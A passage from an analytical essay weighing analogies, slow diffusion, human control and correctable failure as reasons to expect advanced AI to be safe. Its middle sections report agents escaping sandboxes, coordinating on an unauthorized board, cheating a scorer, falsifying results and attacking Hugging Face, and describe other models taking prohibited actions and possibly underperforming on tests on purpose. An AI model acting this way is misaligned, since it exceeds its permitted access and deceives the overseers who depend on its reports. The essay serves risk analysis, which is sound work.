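For accidents with civilian AI, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the comparison with nuclear power, which had no arms race. They argue this was because a country that was careless with reactors would suffer most of the harm itself. Fear of accidents instead led to a backlash in many countries that severely limited the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to have the same reason to be careful about adopting AI, so they see no obvious reason for an arms race in its careless use.

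The inference depends on accidents being local. Reactor accidents are not entirely local, since fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, and AI accidents could be much less so. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They answer that such a concentration of power would be the bigger problem and recommend preventing it. They also discuss an agent that escapes and copies itself, but treat that as misalignment, not as an accident. The analogy with nuclear power therefore applies much better to a hospital's faulty diagnostic system than to the failures that worry people most. It also supports a fairly modest conclusion, since governments that did not race could still suffer a catastrophe.

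### Markets and bureaucracies

In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) draws on work with the statistician Cosma Shalizi and others to compare AI with institutions. They describe markets and bureaucracies as enormous, impersonal systems that process information. A market price, for instance, lets a manufacturer respond to a copper shortage without knowing what caused it. Large language models similarly turn a vast amount of human writing into something people can use. All three systems condense more knowledge than any one person could hold.

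Farrell infers that AI will change how people relate to one another and cause political struggles over who benefits, as markets and bureaucracies did. The analogy works well here because those institutions had these effects by changing who knows what and who decides, and AI is likely to do the same. He does not claim that AI will be safe, and he stresses that markets and states can crush individuals.

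A further argument is that people already live with inhuman systems more powerful than themselves, such as states, and have survived. But states organized wars and famines that killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century. The argument also needs a reason to expect that what limited institutions would limit advanced AI too. Institutions have had to work through people, who can disobey orders, go on strike or vote a government out. Advanced AI would need far less human cooperation, so what most likely limited institutions may not limit it.

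### A more capable species

In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence within thirty years. As Farrell quotes him, such a machine would not be humanity's tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". In this analogy, machines would have a large advantage in intelligence over humans, as humans have over other animals. That advantage gave people power over other animals, whose survival now often depends on what people want.

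Narayanan and Kapoor deny this link. They argue that nobody can measure the intelligence of different species on a single scale, and that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be another tool that increases human power.

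People's power over chimpanzees may come from tools and knowledge, which is a good objection to treating intelligence alone as the cause. But if so, an AI system that controlled its own tools and knowledge could also gain power. Whether AI will remain a tool is the point in dispute, so someone making this objection can't assume that it will.

A more important difference is that human developers can design AI systems, test them and decide whether to keep them running, at least at first, while chimpanzees had no such control over humans. The comparison with species therefore supports taking loss of control seriously, which is the most an analogy can establish under Bartha's tests, but it is weak evidence that people will lose control. The same standard applies to analogies with electricity that are used to argue AI will be safe.

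### One analogy or many cases

A single case can be enough to predict another if people know what determines the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a used car whose value depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, color and accident history. If two cars match on all of these, people can infer the value of one from the value of the other. Nobody has such a list for global catastrophes. Without a known link between the features two technologies share and the risk of catastrophe, an analogy to one safe technology is only a sample of one, and Laplace's rule would put the chance of catastrophe next time at one in three.

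*Analysis of key AI analogies*, a forum post that examines seven comparisons, warns that relying on a single one can cause blind spots and overconfidence. It says no precedent closely matches AI across the more than fifty features that matter for governing it. An analogy only needs to match on the factors that produce the outcome in question, but the warning is still useful because someone with only one comparison in mind may overlook a route to disaster that the past technology did not have.

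Several analogies are most useful together when they share a cause. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, electricity, computers and the internet all spread slowly because developers and users had to learn from each other, so the three together are better evidence of slow productivity gains than electricity alone. The cases people cite for safety are more like Norton's samples of wax, because the harm in each is limited for a different reason. Electricity does most of its harm nearby, bombs need scarce materials, and institutions need people to carry out their orders.

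A single analogy therefore gives stronger support than a count of past cases when its advocate states the causal link and can check that it holds for AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for productivity. None of these comparisons gives similar support to the claim that advanced AI will not cause a global catastrophe.

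## Whether slow diffusion protected people and still does

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a "normal technology" depends heavily on slow diffusion, which they think gives people time to adapt before a technology can do widespread damage. Economists have good evidence that earlier technologies spread slowly, but it is much harder to establish that slow diffusion is why none of them caused a global catastrophe. AI is also spreading at very different speeds among consumers, in hospitals, inside the companies that build it, and among people who want to do harm.

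### How long earlier technologies took

The broadest evidence comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which fits an economic model to data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely between technologies and countries, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

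Countries that adopted technologies long after others raise the average lag to 45 years, so the inventors' own country didn't necessarily wait that long. Late adopters can also learn from accidents elsewhere, an advantage the first country to adopt lacks. If a hazard could spread around the world from one place, the first country's lag, which is the shortest, matters most.

The best-known case of slow diffusion within one country is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. As History News Network recounts, they eventually realized they could put a whole factory on one floor, arrange it so materials flowed smoothly, and give each worker a small motor to start and stop at will. Workers then made more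 decisions, so they needed more training and different contracts. Owners had another reason to change after the First World War led to immigration controls that cut off the supply of cheap, untrained labor.

Productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s, four decades after electricity first went on sale. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration to the new kind of factory, which needed less fixed capital and less labor for the same output.

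People were exposed to the dangers of electricity during those four decades, while they were still waiting for its benefits. Overhead wires were killing New Yorkers in the 1880s, when factories had hardly begun to gain from electric power. A technology can therefore spread enough to hurt people long before it has a visible effect on productivity statistics.

### How a delay could keep people safe

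Slow diffusion could protect people by keeping the number of users small while engineers and regulators look for faults. Suppose that two technologies each start with 1,000 users, and each has a fault that nobody notices for five years. Use of the first doubles every ten years, and use of the second doubles every year. If N is the number of users at the start and d is the doubling time in years, the number of users after L years is

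N × 2^(L/d).

| | Use doubles every ten years | Use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Users at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users when someone notices the fault (5 years) | about 1,400 | 32,000 |
| Users when engineers have fixed it (7 years) | about 1,600 | 128,000 |

When someone notices the fault, the fast technology has about 23 times as many users as the slow one. If engineers need two more years to fix it, the ratio rises to almost 80, because people keep adopting the faulty version.

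How well slow diffusion protects people depends on how many times a technology's use doubles before they notice a fault. Chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants looked safe for more than forty years, long enough for even a technology whose use doubles only once a decade to reach sixteen times its original number of users. Someone also has to act on what people learn. Leaded gasoline was on sale for about half a century before the United States began to phase it out, although some doctors had warned about it from the start.

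The example somewhat overstates the danger of fast diffusion, because heavy use reveals some faults sooner. Suppose the fault appears after about 6,000 person-years of use. The slow technology still takes five years to reach that total, while the fast one takes a little over two. By then the fast one has about 5,100 users, less than four times as many as the slow one has after five years. Fast diffusion is therefore most dangerous when harm takes a long time to develop no matter how many people use the technology, as with a chemical that causes cancer decades later.

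In both versions of the example, the total harm grows with the number of users. This is roughly true of car crashes and boiler explosions, but not of a technology that would let a single user kill millions of people.

### Long lags and no catastrophes

Comin and Hobijn's data are evidence that adoption lagged behind invention, but they don't show that the lags prevented a catastrophe. Telephones and electricity could have spread within a year without endangering civilization.

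Neither fast-spreading nor slow-spreading technologies have caused a global catastrophe, so comparing them doesn't help much in judging whether slow diffusion protected people. The safety of newer technologies, which spread faster, is only slight evidence that slowness was not essential, because most of them probably could not have caused a global catastrophe at any speed. Researchers could also compare the two groups on ordinary accidents, and that comparison might well favor slow diffusion.

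Nuclear weapons are the main exception to slow diffusion and one of the few technologies that could have caused a global catastrophe. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of fission, the splitting of atoms, in Berlin in December 1938. Less than seven years later, in August 1945, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The bomb could do harm without being widely adopted, because one government built it and used it on people who had no part in adopting it. More than 100,000 people died in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

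A defender of slow diffusion could answer that two bombs did not threaten civilization, and that the United States and the Soviet Union needed many more years to build arsenals that did. Those years gave governments time to respond, although the Baruch Plan for international control failed early on. But the length of the delay depended far more on how fast the two governments produced warheads than on how fast the technology spread through society.

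Nuclear weapons have spread very slowly between countries, and only nine have them after eighty years. This probably makes nuclear war less likely, but it does little to limit how bad a war would be, because the two largest arsenals are enough to cause a global catastrophe.

### AI adoption in 2026

AI has reached people much faster than the technologies in Comin and Hobijn's data did on average. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, about one in seven people, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. CTV News reported 900 million for late February.

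The length of the lag depends on which invention we count from. ChatGPT dates from 2022, the transformer (the type of neural network behind it) from 2017, and early neural networks from the 1950s. AI looks like a slow technology if we count from the 1950s. The later dates are more relevant to safety, because nobody could have found the faults of today's systems by studying the neural networks of the 1950s.

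Since August 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have regularly surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports that in their August 2026 survey, 60.8 percent of respondents used generative AI, and 40.5 percent of workers used it for their jobs. Workers spent 5.3 percent of all working hours using it and saved an estimated 2.1 percent. Generative AI had reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took, no doubt partly because people could use it on computers and phones they already owned.

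Use at work had been higher in May, when 45 percent of workers used generative AI, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts its share of working hours at 6.3 percent that quarter, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. It is unclear why use fell in August, and one quarter is too little to establish a trend. Up to May, the share of hours was doubling roughly every two and a half years, a rate between those of the two technologies in the example. Frequent use has grown faster. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August.

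The figures also depend on what researchers count as use, so people can choose ones that make AI's spread look fast or slow. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45 percent of American workers used AI for their work at least once a month. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55 percent had used it for at least one of 11 tasks. Estimates for firms are much further apart. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 percent of the firms surveyed in four countries used it.

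The economic effects so far are small. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues attribute the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

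The economist Jason Furman reached a similar conclusion that November in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026), where he calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centers has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent when combined with the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from higher spending and would occur even if the data centers did nothing useful.

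Bick and colleagues describe current use as "widespread but shallow". More than four fifths of occupations have adoption rates above 20 percent, but there is no task for which more than 70 percent of workers use generative AI. They write the total gain in productivity as a sum over tasks,

Σ ω × a × g,

where ω is a task's share of all work, a is the share of workers who use AI for it, and g is the gain in productivity for those who do. If 30 percent of workers use AI for a task and become 10 percent more productive at it, output from that task rises by 3 percent.

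When each user adds a separate harm, as with bad advice or faulty code, low adoption limits total harm just as it limits productivity gains. But small productivity gains are almost no evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that a single user or developer could cause.

### Consumers and high-stakes work

The table applies the five tests for a protective mechanism to slow diffusion among four groups. The second row is about the past, and the last three are about AI.

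| Test | Consumers | High-stakes work | AI companies | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cause identified? | Yes | Yes | No, developers are the first users | Partly, as time spent gaining skill |
| Did safety depend on it? | For some ordinary harms | For some ordinary accidents | No evidence | Unclear |
| Is it present? | Barely | Yes, in hands-on work | No | Less as AI supplies skill |
| Is it strong enough? | No | For faults that appear quickly | No | No, one group may be enough |
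| Can the hazard go round it? | Yes | Yes, through informal use | Yes | Yes |

Most of the delay among consumers has already gone. What remains would give little protection against new faults, because people don't have to adopt a service again when its owner updates it. A new type of brake reached drivers only as they replaced their cars, which took years, but a company with a billion users can give most of them a new model within days. In the formula, N is then a billion from the start, so the doubling time hardly matters.

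Most harms to consumers would still be far too small to count as a global catastrophe. A chatbot that gave a billion people slightly worse medical advice could cause many deaths, but people would have a good chance of noticing and stopping it. Rapid diffusion among consumers is more worrying if a fault stays hidden for years, or if many people come to depend on a system before anyone discovers the fault.

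The delay has persisted most in hands-on work where mistakes can injure people. Bick and colleagues combined four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026 and found that about 10 percent of licensed practical and vocational nurses used generative AI at work. No respondent reported using it to assist with medical procedures, maintain medical equipment, drive trucks or inspect electrical systems for defects. The researchers suggest that responsibility or liability may limit its use in work that involves care or safety. Better models would not remove an employer's liability, so liability could also delay the use of advanced AI.

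These zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Bick and colleagues included tasks with as few as 20 responses. If 14 percent of the workers who do a task used AI for it, a random sample of 20 would still contain no users about one time in twenty. The surveys also covered only generative AI that workers knew they were using, so they would miss a self-driving truck or a prediction tool like Epic's for sepsis.

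People have adopted AI much faster in high-stakes work done at a desk. About 80 percent of chief executives and 80 percent of personal financial advisors used generative AI at work. Bick and colleagues also found that clerical and administrative workers used it less than earlier predictions of AI's effects on jobs implied, perhaps because of compliance and data privacy rules, while workers with a lot of autonomy used it more. An institution's caution seems to slow adoption much more among staff who need permission than among the people who run the institution.

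People will probably also come to use AI for more of their work. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply it to more of their tasks, which fits the idea that people learn to use it once and then find other uses. If so, later capabilities should spread through a workplace faster than the first ones did. Advanced AI could shorten the delay further by doing the integration and training that slowed earlier technologies. Legal approval would still delay use if managers waited for it.

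### AI companies and attackers

As the AI Futures Project pointed out, AI companies can use their own models immediately. In Bick and colleagues' data, computer and information research scientists had the highest adoption rate of any occupation, at 87 percent. These scientists work for many kinds of employer, so the figure is only indirect evidence about AI companies. But Carollo and colleagues' examples of AI speeding up research include the use of AI coding tools to accelerate AI research itself.

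The atomic bomb project is a better precedent for this than the electrification of factories. A small group developed the bomb, and its government used it before most people knew it existed. Slow adoption was also irrelevant to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. An AI company can delay its staff's use of a new model to test it. Unlike the slow adoption of electric motors, though, that delay depends on restraint, and managers can shorten it whenever they feel pressure from competitors.

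The precedent is imperfect because the atomic bomb could destroy a city as soon as it was ready, whereas an AI system might still need factories, laboratories or money from outside the company. How much this would slow the system down depends on whether it would need people's cooperation to get these resources or could get them by breaking into other organizations' computers.

Kapoor and Narayanan already accept that slow adoption does not protect people from misuse. Suppose that 2 percent of hospitals use an AI system with a dangerous fault. The fault then has no direct effect on the other 98 percent. Now suppose that 100 groups want to carry out a mass attack, and that each independently has a 2 percent chance of having an AI system capable of helping it succeed. The chance that at least one group has such a system is

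1 − 0.98^100,

or about 87 percent. An adoption rate that keeps almost every hospital safe from the fault makes it likely that some attacker has the means to succeed.

Attackers face delays too. In the past, the years it took to gain the necessary skill may have kept some groups from doing serious harm, although it is hard to know how many would have tried. AI could shorten those years by supplying expertise. Controls on materials may still stop some attackers, but that protection does not depend on AI spreading slowly.

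Average gains from AI are an especially poor guide to attackers because some users gain far more than others. Lazer and colleagues found that the 9 percent of workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all hours saved. If attackers vary as much, a few skilled groups will gain far more than the typical attacker, and those groups are the most dangerous.

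Many defenders have also adopted AI quickly. In Bick and colleagues' surveys, 85 percent of information security analysts used generative AI at work, the second-highest rate of any occupation. That is good for organizations that employ such analysts, but many of the schools and hospitals that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about may not have one.

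## Whether human control carries over

When a technology can do great harm before many people use it, slow diffusion is little protection, and people have to control the technology directly. The argument that they will keep control of advanced AI runs:

1. A technology that makes no plans can cause a global catastrophe only if someone decides to use it destructively or an accident grows to global scale.
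2. Past technologies made no plans.
3. People withheld the destructive decision, and switched machines off or otherwise stopped accidents before they grew that large.
4. People will be able to do the same with advanced AI.
5. Therefore advanced AI will probably cause no global catastrophe.

Advanced AI would make plans, which opens a third route to catastrophe. The system could take a harmful course that nobody chose and that is not an accident in the ordinary sense. A person cannot block this route by refusing if the system does not need their agreement. People would have to stop the system, and it might have a reason to avoid being stopped. It might also conceal what it is doing, which engineers have not had to worry about with boilers.

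The best evidence that refusal has mattered comes from nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more, and correctly reported a false alarm. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack. But people had also created the danger by building the arsenals and threatening to use them, so keeping humans in control doesn't by itself prevent a catastrophe.

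### Pathogens and trading programs

Some older technologies already fit the third premise poorly. A pathogen copies itself, so people can decide whether to make or release one but cannot switch it off afterward. In 1977 an influenza strain that had vanished twenty years earlier reappeared and spread around the world. It was so similar to strains from about 1950 that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Nobody had engineered it, but an engineered virus would be just as hard to recall. The outbreak was fairly mild, partly because many older people were already immune, so human control had little to do with the outcome.

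Automated trading strained human control in a different way, because it was too fast for people to supervise. On May 6, 2010, an American fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, high-frequency traders' programs then bought and resold contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the fund company's program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points during the day, much of it within minutes, and some shares briefly traded for a penny.

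An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Stock exchanges had introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, but the fall in 2010 did not trigger them. Regulators then added circuit breakers for individual stocks. At first, these paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

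The trading halt is a good precedent for human control of fast machines. People did not have to react within seconds, because they had decided in advance when trading should stop. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend circuit breakers for AI too. But every trade in the halted contracts went through one exchange, and the trading programs were not trying to get around the halt. An AI system might run on computers its developers don't control, or learn what triggers the circuit breaker and avoid setting it off.

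### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what they did and why. The investigators were two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), summarized the findings under the same title.

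Each agent was supposed to be isolated in its own sandbox, a restricted computing environment. But between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 joined the attack. An agent that had concluded it could not solve its task legitimately posted the first message, and more than 50 others posted within a few hours.

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and soon found a general way to cheat. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected how they had got their answers, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. In more than 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators analyzed, agents had deliberately falsified some of the recorded results. All the examples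 the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

This attack is a small example of the third route, though the agents were pursuing a good score rather than power. Nobody chose the attack, and it was not a mechanical failure like a burst boiler. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part, but this did not change what the others did.

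A refusal is more effective when an action needs several people's agreement. If three officers must all agree to a missile launch, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of agreeing because of a false alarm, the launch goes ahead 0.1 percent of the time. But if any one of 1,200 agents can start an attack, and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 70 percent. Copies of the same model are not independent, so the chance of at least one attack may be lower, but if one copy attacks, others are more likely to attack.

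### How often models break the rules

Other companies' agents have also exceeded their limits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and, according to The Decoder, documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in tests of cybersecurity skill. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or took a prohibited action, and it did not specifically prompt any model to cheat. The Decoder reports that every frontier model AISI tested tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. The measured cheating rates are lower bounds, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases.

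Even a model that cheated in only 1 percent of tasks would cheat 10,000 times if a company ran a million of them. Most of these cases would probably be trivial, since cheating on a task is far from trying to seize power. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that even if the rate stayed constant, the consequences could grow, because more capable models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect.

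### Safe because the models were not capable enough

Despite these incidents, no AI system has caused a global catastrophe, and an outside review of one company's models gives a reason that has little to do with human control. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low".

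Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for this rating. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing). It also argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, partly because of experience with earlier Anthropic models. Finally, it argues that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave, though it calls this only "somewhat likely" for pervasive misalignment that went undetected.

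Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

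The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions before publication. They judged the evidence for the safeguards too weak to justify the low rating by itself, but they did not show that the safeguards would fail.

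A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one, to be misaligned in a way that leads it to try, and to get past the safeguards. Let c be the probability of the first, m the probability of the second given the first, and f the probability of the third given the other two. The risk is then

c × m × f.

If c is 1 percent, the risk cannot exceed 1 percent, even if the model is certainly misaligned and the safeguards are useless. With m at 20 percent and f at 50 percent, the risk is 0.1 percent. If c rises to 90 percent and nothing else changes, the risk is 9 percent. But m and f might also change, because a more capable model could be better at evading safeguards, while developers might improve them.

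As long as c is tiny, a clean record is almost certain whether the safeguards are good or bad, so it provides almost no evidence about them. Someone who counts only catastrophes will see years of what looks like successful human control, even if the models could not have caused a catastrophe even without controls.

Limited capability is a real protective mechanism, but AI companies are working to remove it, as physicists once worked to overcome the obstacle that made uranium seem safe. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its own analysis that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

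A related danger is that AI automates research and development, including AI research, and METR's reviews of this danger suggest that the protection is already weakening. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It found the company's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 was incapable of research and development in key fields. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low, but found it plausible that these models had crossed an early warning threshold.

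Developers may notice when this protection is ending, since they test what their models can do. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated: models score too high for the tests to be informative. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which makes covert capabilities especially hard to measure.

Outside auditors can help, but they depend on companies for information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

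### Incidents that people noticed and contained

Optimists about control can reply that companies found these incidents and stopped them before they did serious harm. OpenAI later paused the training of its most capable models, which shows that people could still switch the machines off. Anthropic also searched for its own incidents and disclosed what it found.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other incident as serious. This is fairly good evidence that such incidents were rare among the activities it searched.

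The incidents are weaker evidence that people notice such problems promptly. The fourth happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and Greenblatt notes that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. A delay of months is tolerable when the damage is small, but it might not be if an agent were copying itself or helping to make a weapon.

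Finding the incidents also required AI. The first stage of Anthropic's larger search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed them. A person spending ten minutes on each and working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 750 years. The Hugging Face investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 models to analyze transcripts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. In one case the model's analysis did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. Human control of large numbers of agents already depends partly on whether other AI systems report honestly and accurately.

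Optimists can also blame the incidents on human mistakes. In all four of Anthropic's cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic, in a letter it later walked back, had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems and makes its behavior less alarming. But people will make such mistakes again, so a protective mechanism has to work when they do.

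Benton (2026) left Anthropic in August 2026 and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he attributes Anthropic's avoidance of an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly to luck. He also argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, which would make it unwise to rely on luck.

### Giving up control by choice

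The optimists also reply that organizations choose how much to delegate. An AI system cannot run a power grid unless someone connects it to one, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to demand good performance on minor tasks first. But organizations can also choose to delegate too much.

Many small delegations to AI can add up, even though letting an AI system drive a car is very different from letting it govern society. In the stock market, each firm automated its own trades because it expected to make money. By 2010 the programs' combined behavior was too fast for people to manage, though no one had decided to hand the market over to them. AI companies may be automating their research in a similar way. Mowshowitz quotes the same critic as saying that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks, and reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers this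 ordinary business. If competitors do the same, a company that insists on human decisions may fall behind.

### The five tests

Human control passes the first test because its causes can be identified. Investigators can observe whether an officer refuses an order or whether a circuit breaker halts trading.

The second test is harder, since ploughs and many other past technologies would have been safe without human control. Control probably mattered most for nuclear weapons, although it is unclear how many false alarms would have led to war if nobody had refused to act on them. The AI record so far adds little, because METR attributes the low risk mainly to limited capability.

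People have partial control over AI. Companies can still shut down the models they run and require a person's approval for dangerous actions. But agents now take many steps without anyone's approval, and nobody at OpenAI had to approve the attack on Hugging Face.

Whether human control is strong enough depends on how capable the systems are and how much warning they give. People have ended the known incidents before they caused a catastrophe. There is much less reason to think people could stop a system that hid its behavior from both them and AI monitors, because almost all the evidence comes from agents that were bad at hiding or from tests in which they had little reason to hide.

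Human control does worst on the fifth test. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers, but not every copy that people have downloaded or stolen. Someone who controls such a copy may also want to do harm, in which case human control is part of the danger. A company could prevent some of this by securing its models and keeping them off the open internet, but it cannot make its competitors do the same.

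## Whether failures can still be corrected in time

People can lose control of a machine and still avoid catastrophe if they recover from the failure and prevent the next one. Aircraft, medicines and refrigerants all did harm that nobody intended, and people then made them safer. Someone who expects the same of advanced AI is relying on correctable failure, which has five steps:

1. People survive the failure and can still respond.
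2. Someone notices it.
3. Investigators trace it to its cause.
4. Someone finds a fix.
5. The fix reaches the people at risk before the failure recurs on a catastrophic scale.

The last four steps take time. Let n, c, f and s be the times needed to notice the failure, trace its cause, find a fix and spread it, and let g be the time until a catastrophe would otherwise happen. Correction works only if

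n + c + f + s < g.

Advanced AI could shorten both the time people need to find and fix faults and the time they have to do so. The formula does not include survival, because extra time helps only if people survive.

### Wildavsky and Collingridge

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He opposed requiring proof that a technology is harmless before anyone may try it, because people often can't discover its dangers without using it. A ban also deprives them of whatever protection the technology would have given. His example was jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run and lowers it the rest of the time.

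Wildavsky thought people should work to prevent a danger only when they can predict it and know how to counter it. Otherwise they should mostly build their ability to recover, because money spent guarding against the wrong danger can't be spent on the real one. Kapoor and Narayanan give a similar reason for preferring resilience.

Wildavsky also discussed an objection by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who argued that trial and error is suitable only when errors are small and people can recognize and correct them immediately. Goodin thought that nuclear power met neither condition. His objection limits Wildavsky's argument but doesn't refute it. Learning from mistakes is a good policy when the mistakes do little harm, but this doesn't justify a trial that could kill everyone who might learn from it.

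David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different limit in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the formula, n is long and use grows in the meantime, which makes f and s longer too.

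Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they can still change after discovering a mistake. AI developers face such a choice when they release a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but if the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall every copy.

### How air travel became safer

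Commercial aviation is probably the best example of trial and error working. According to a 2014 study by the insurer Allianz, the fatal accident rate of American airlines fell from about 40 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than two within ten years, and to about 0.1 by the time of the study. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the risk to passengers worldwide fell from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, which means it halved about every nine years.

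The first attempt to correct a fault can fail, as it did with the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its other Comets, and engineers modified the parts they suspected without knowing the cause. Flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators then put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue at the corner of an opening. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958.

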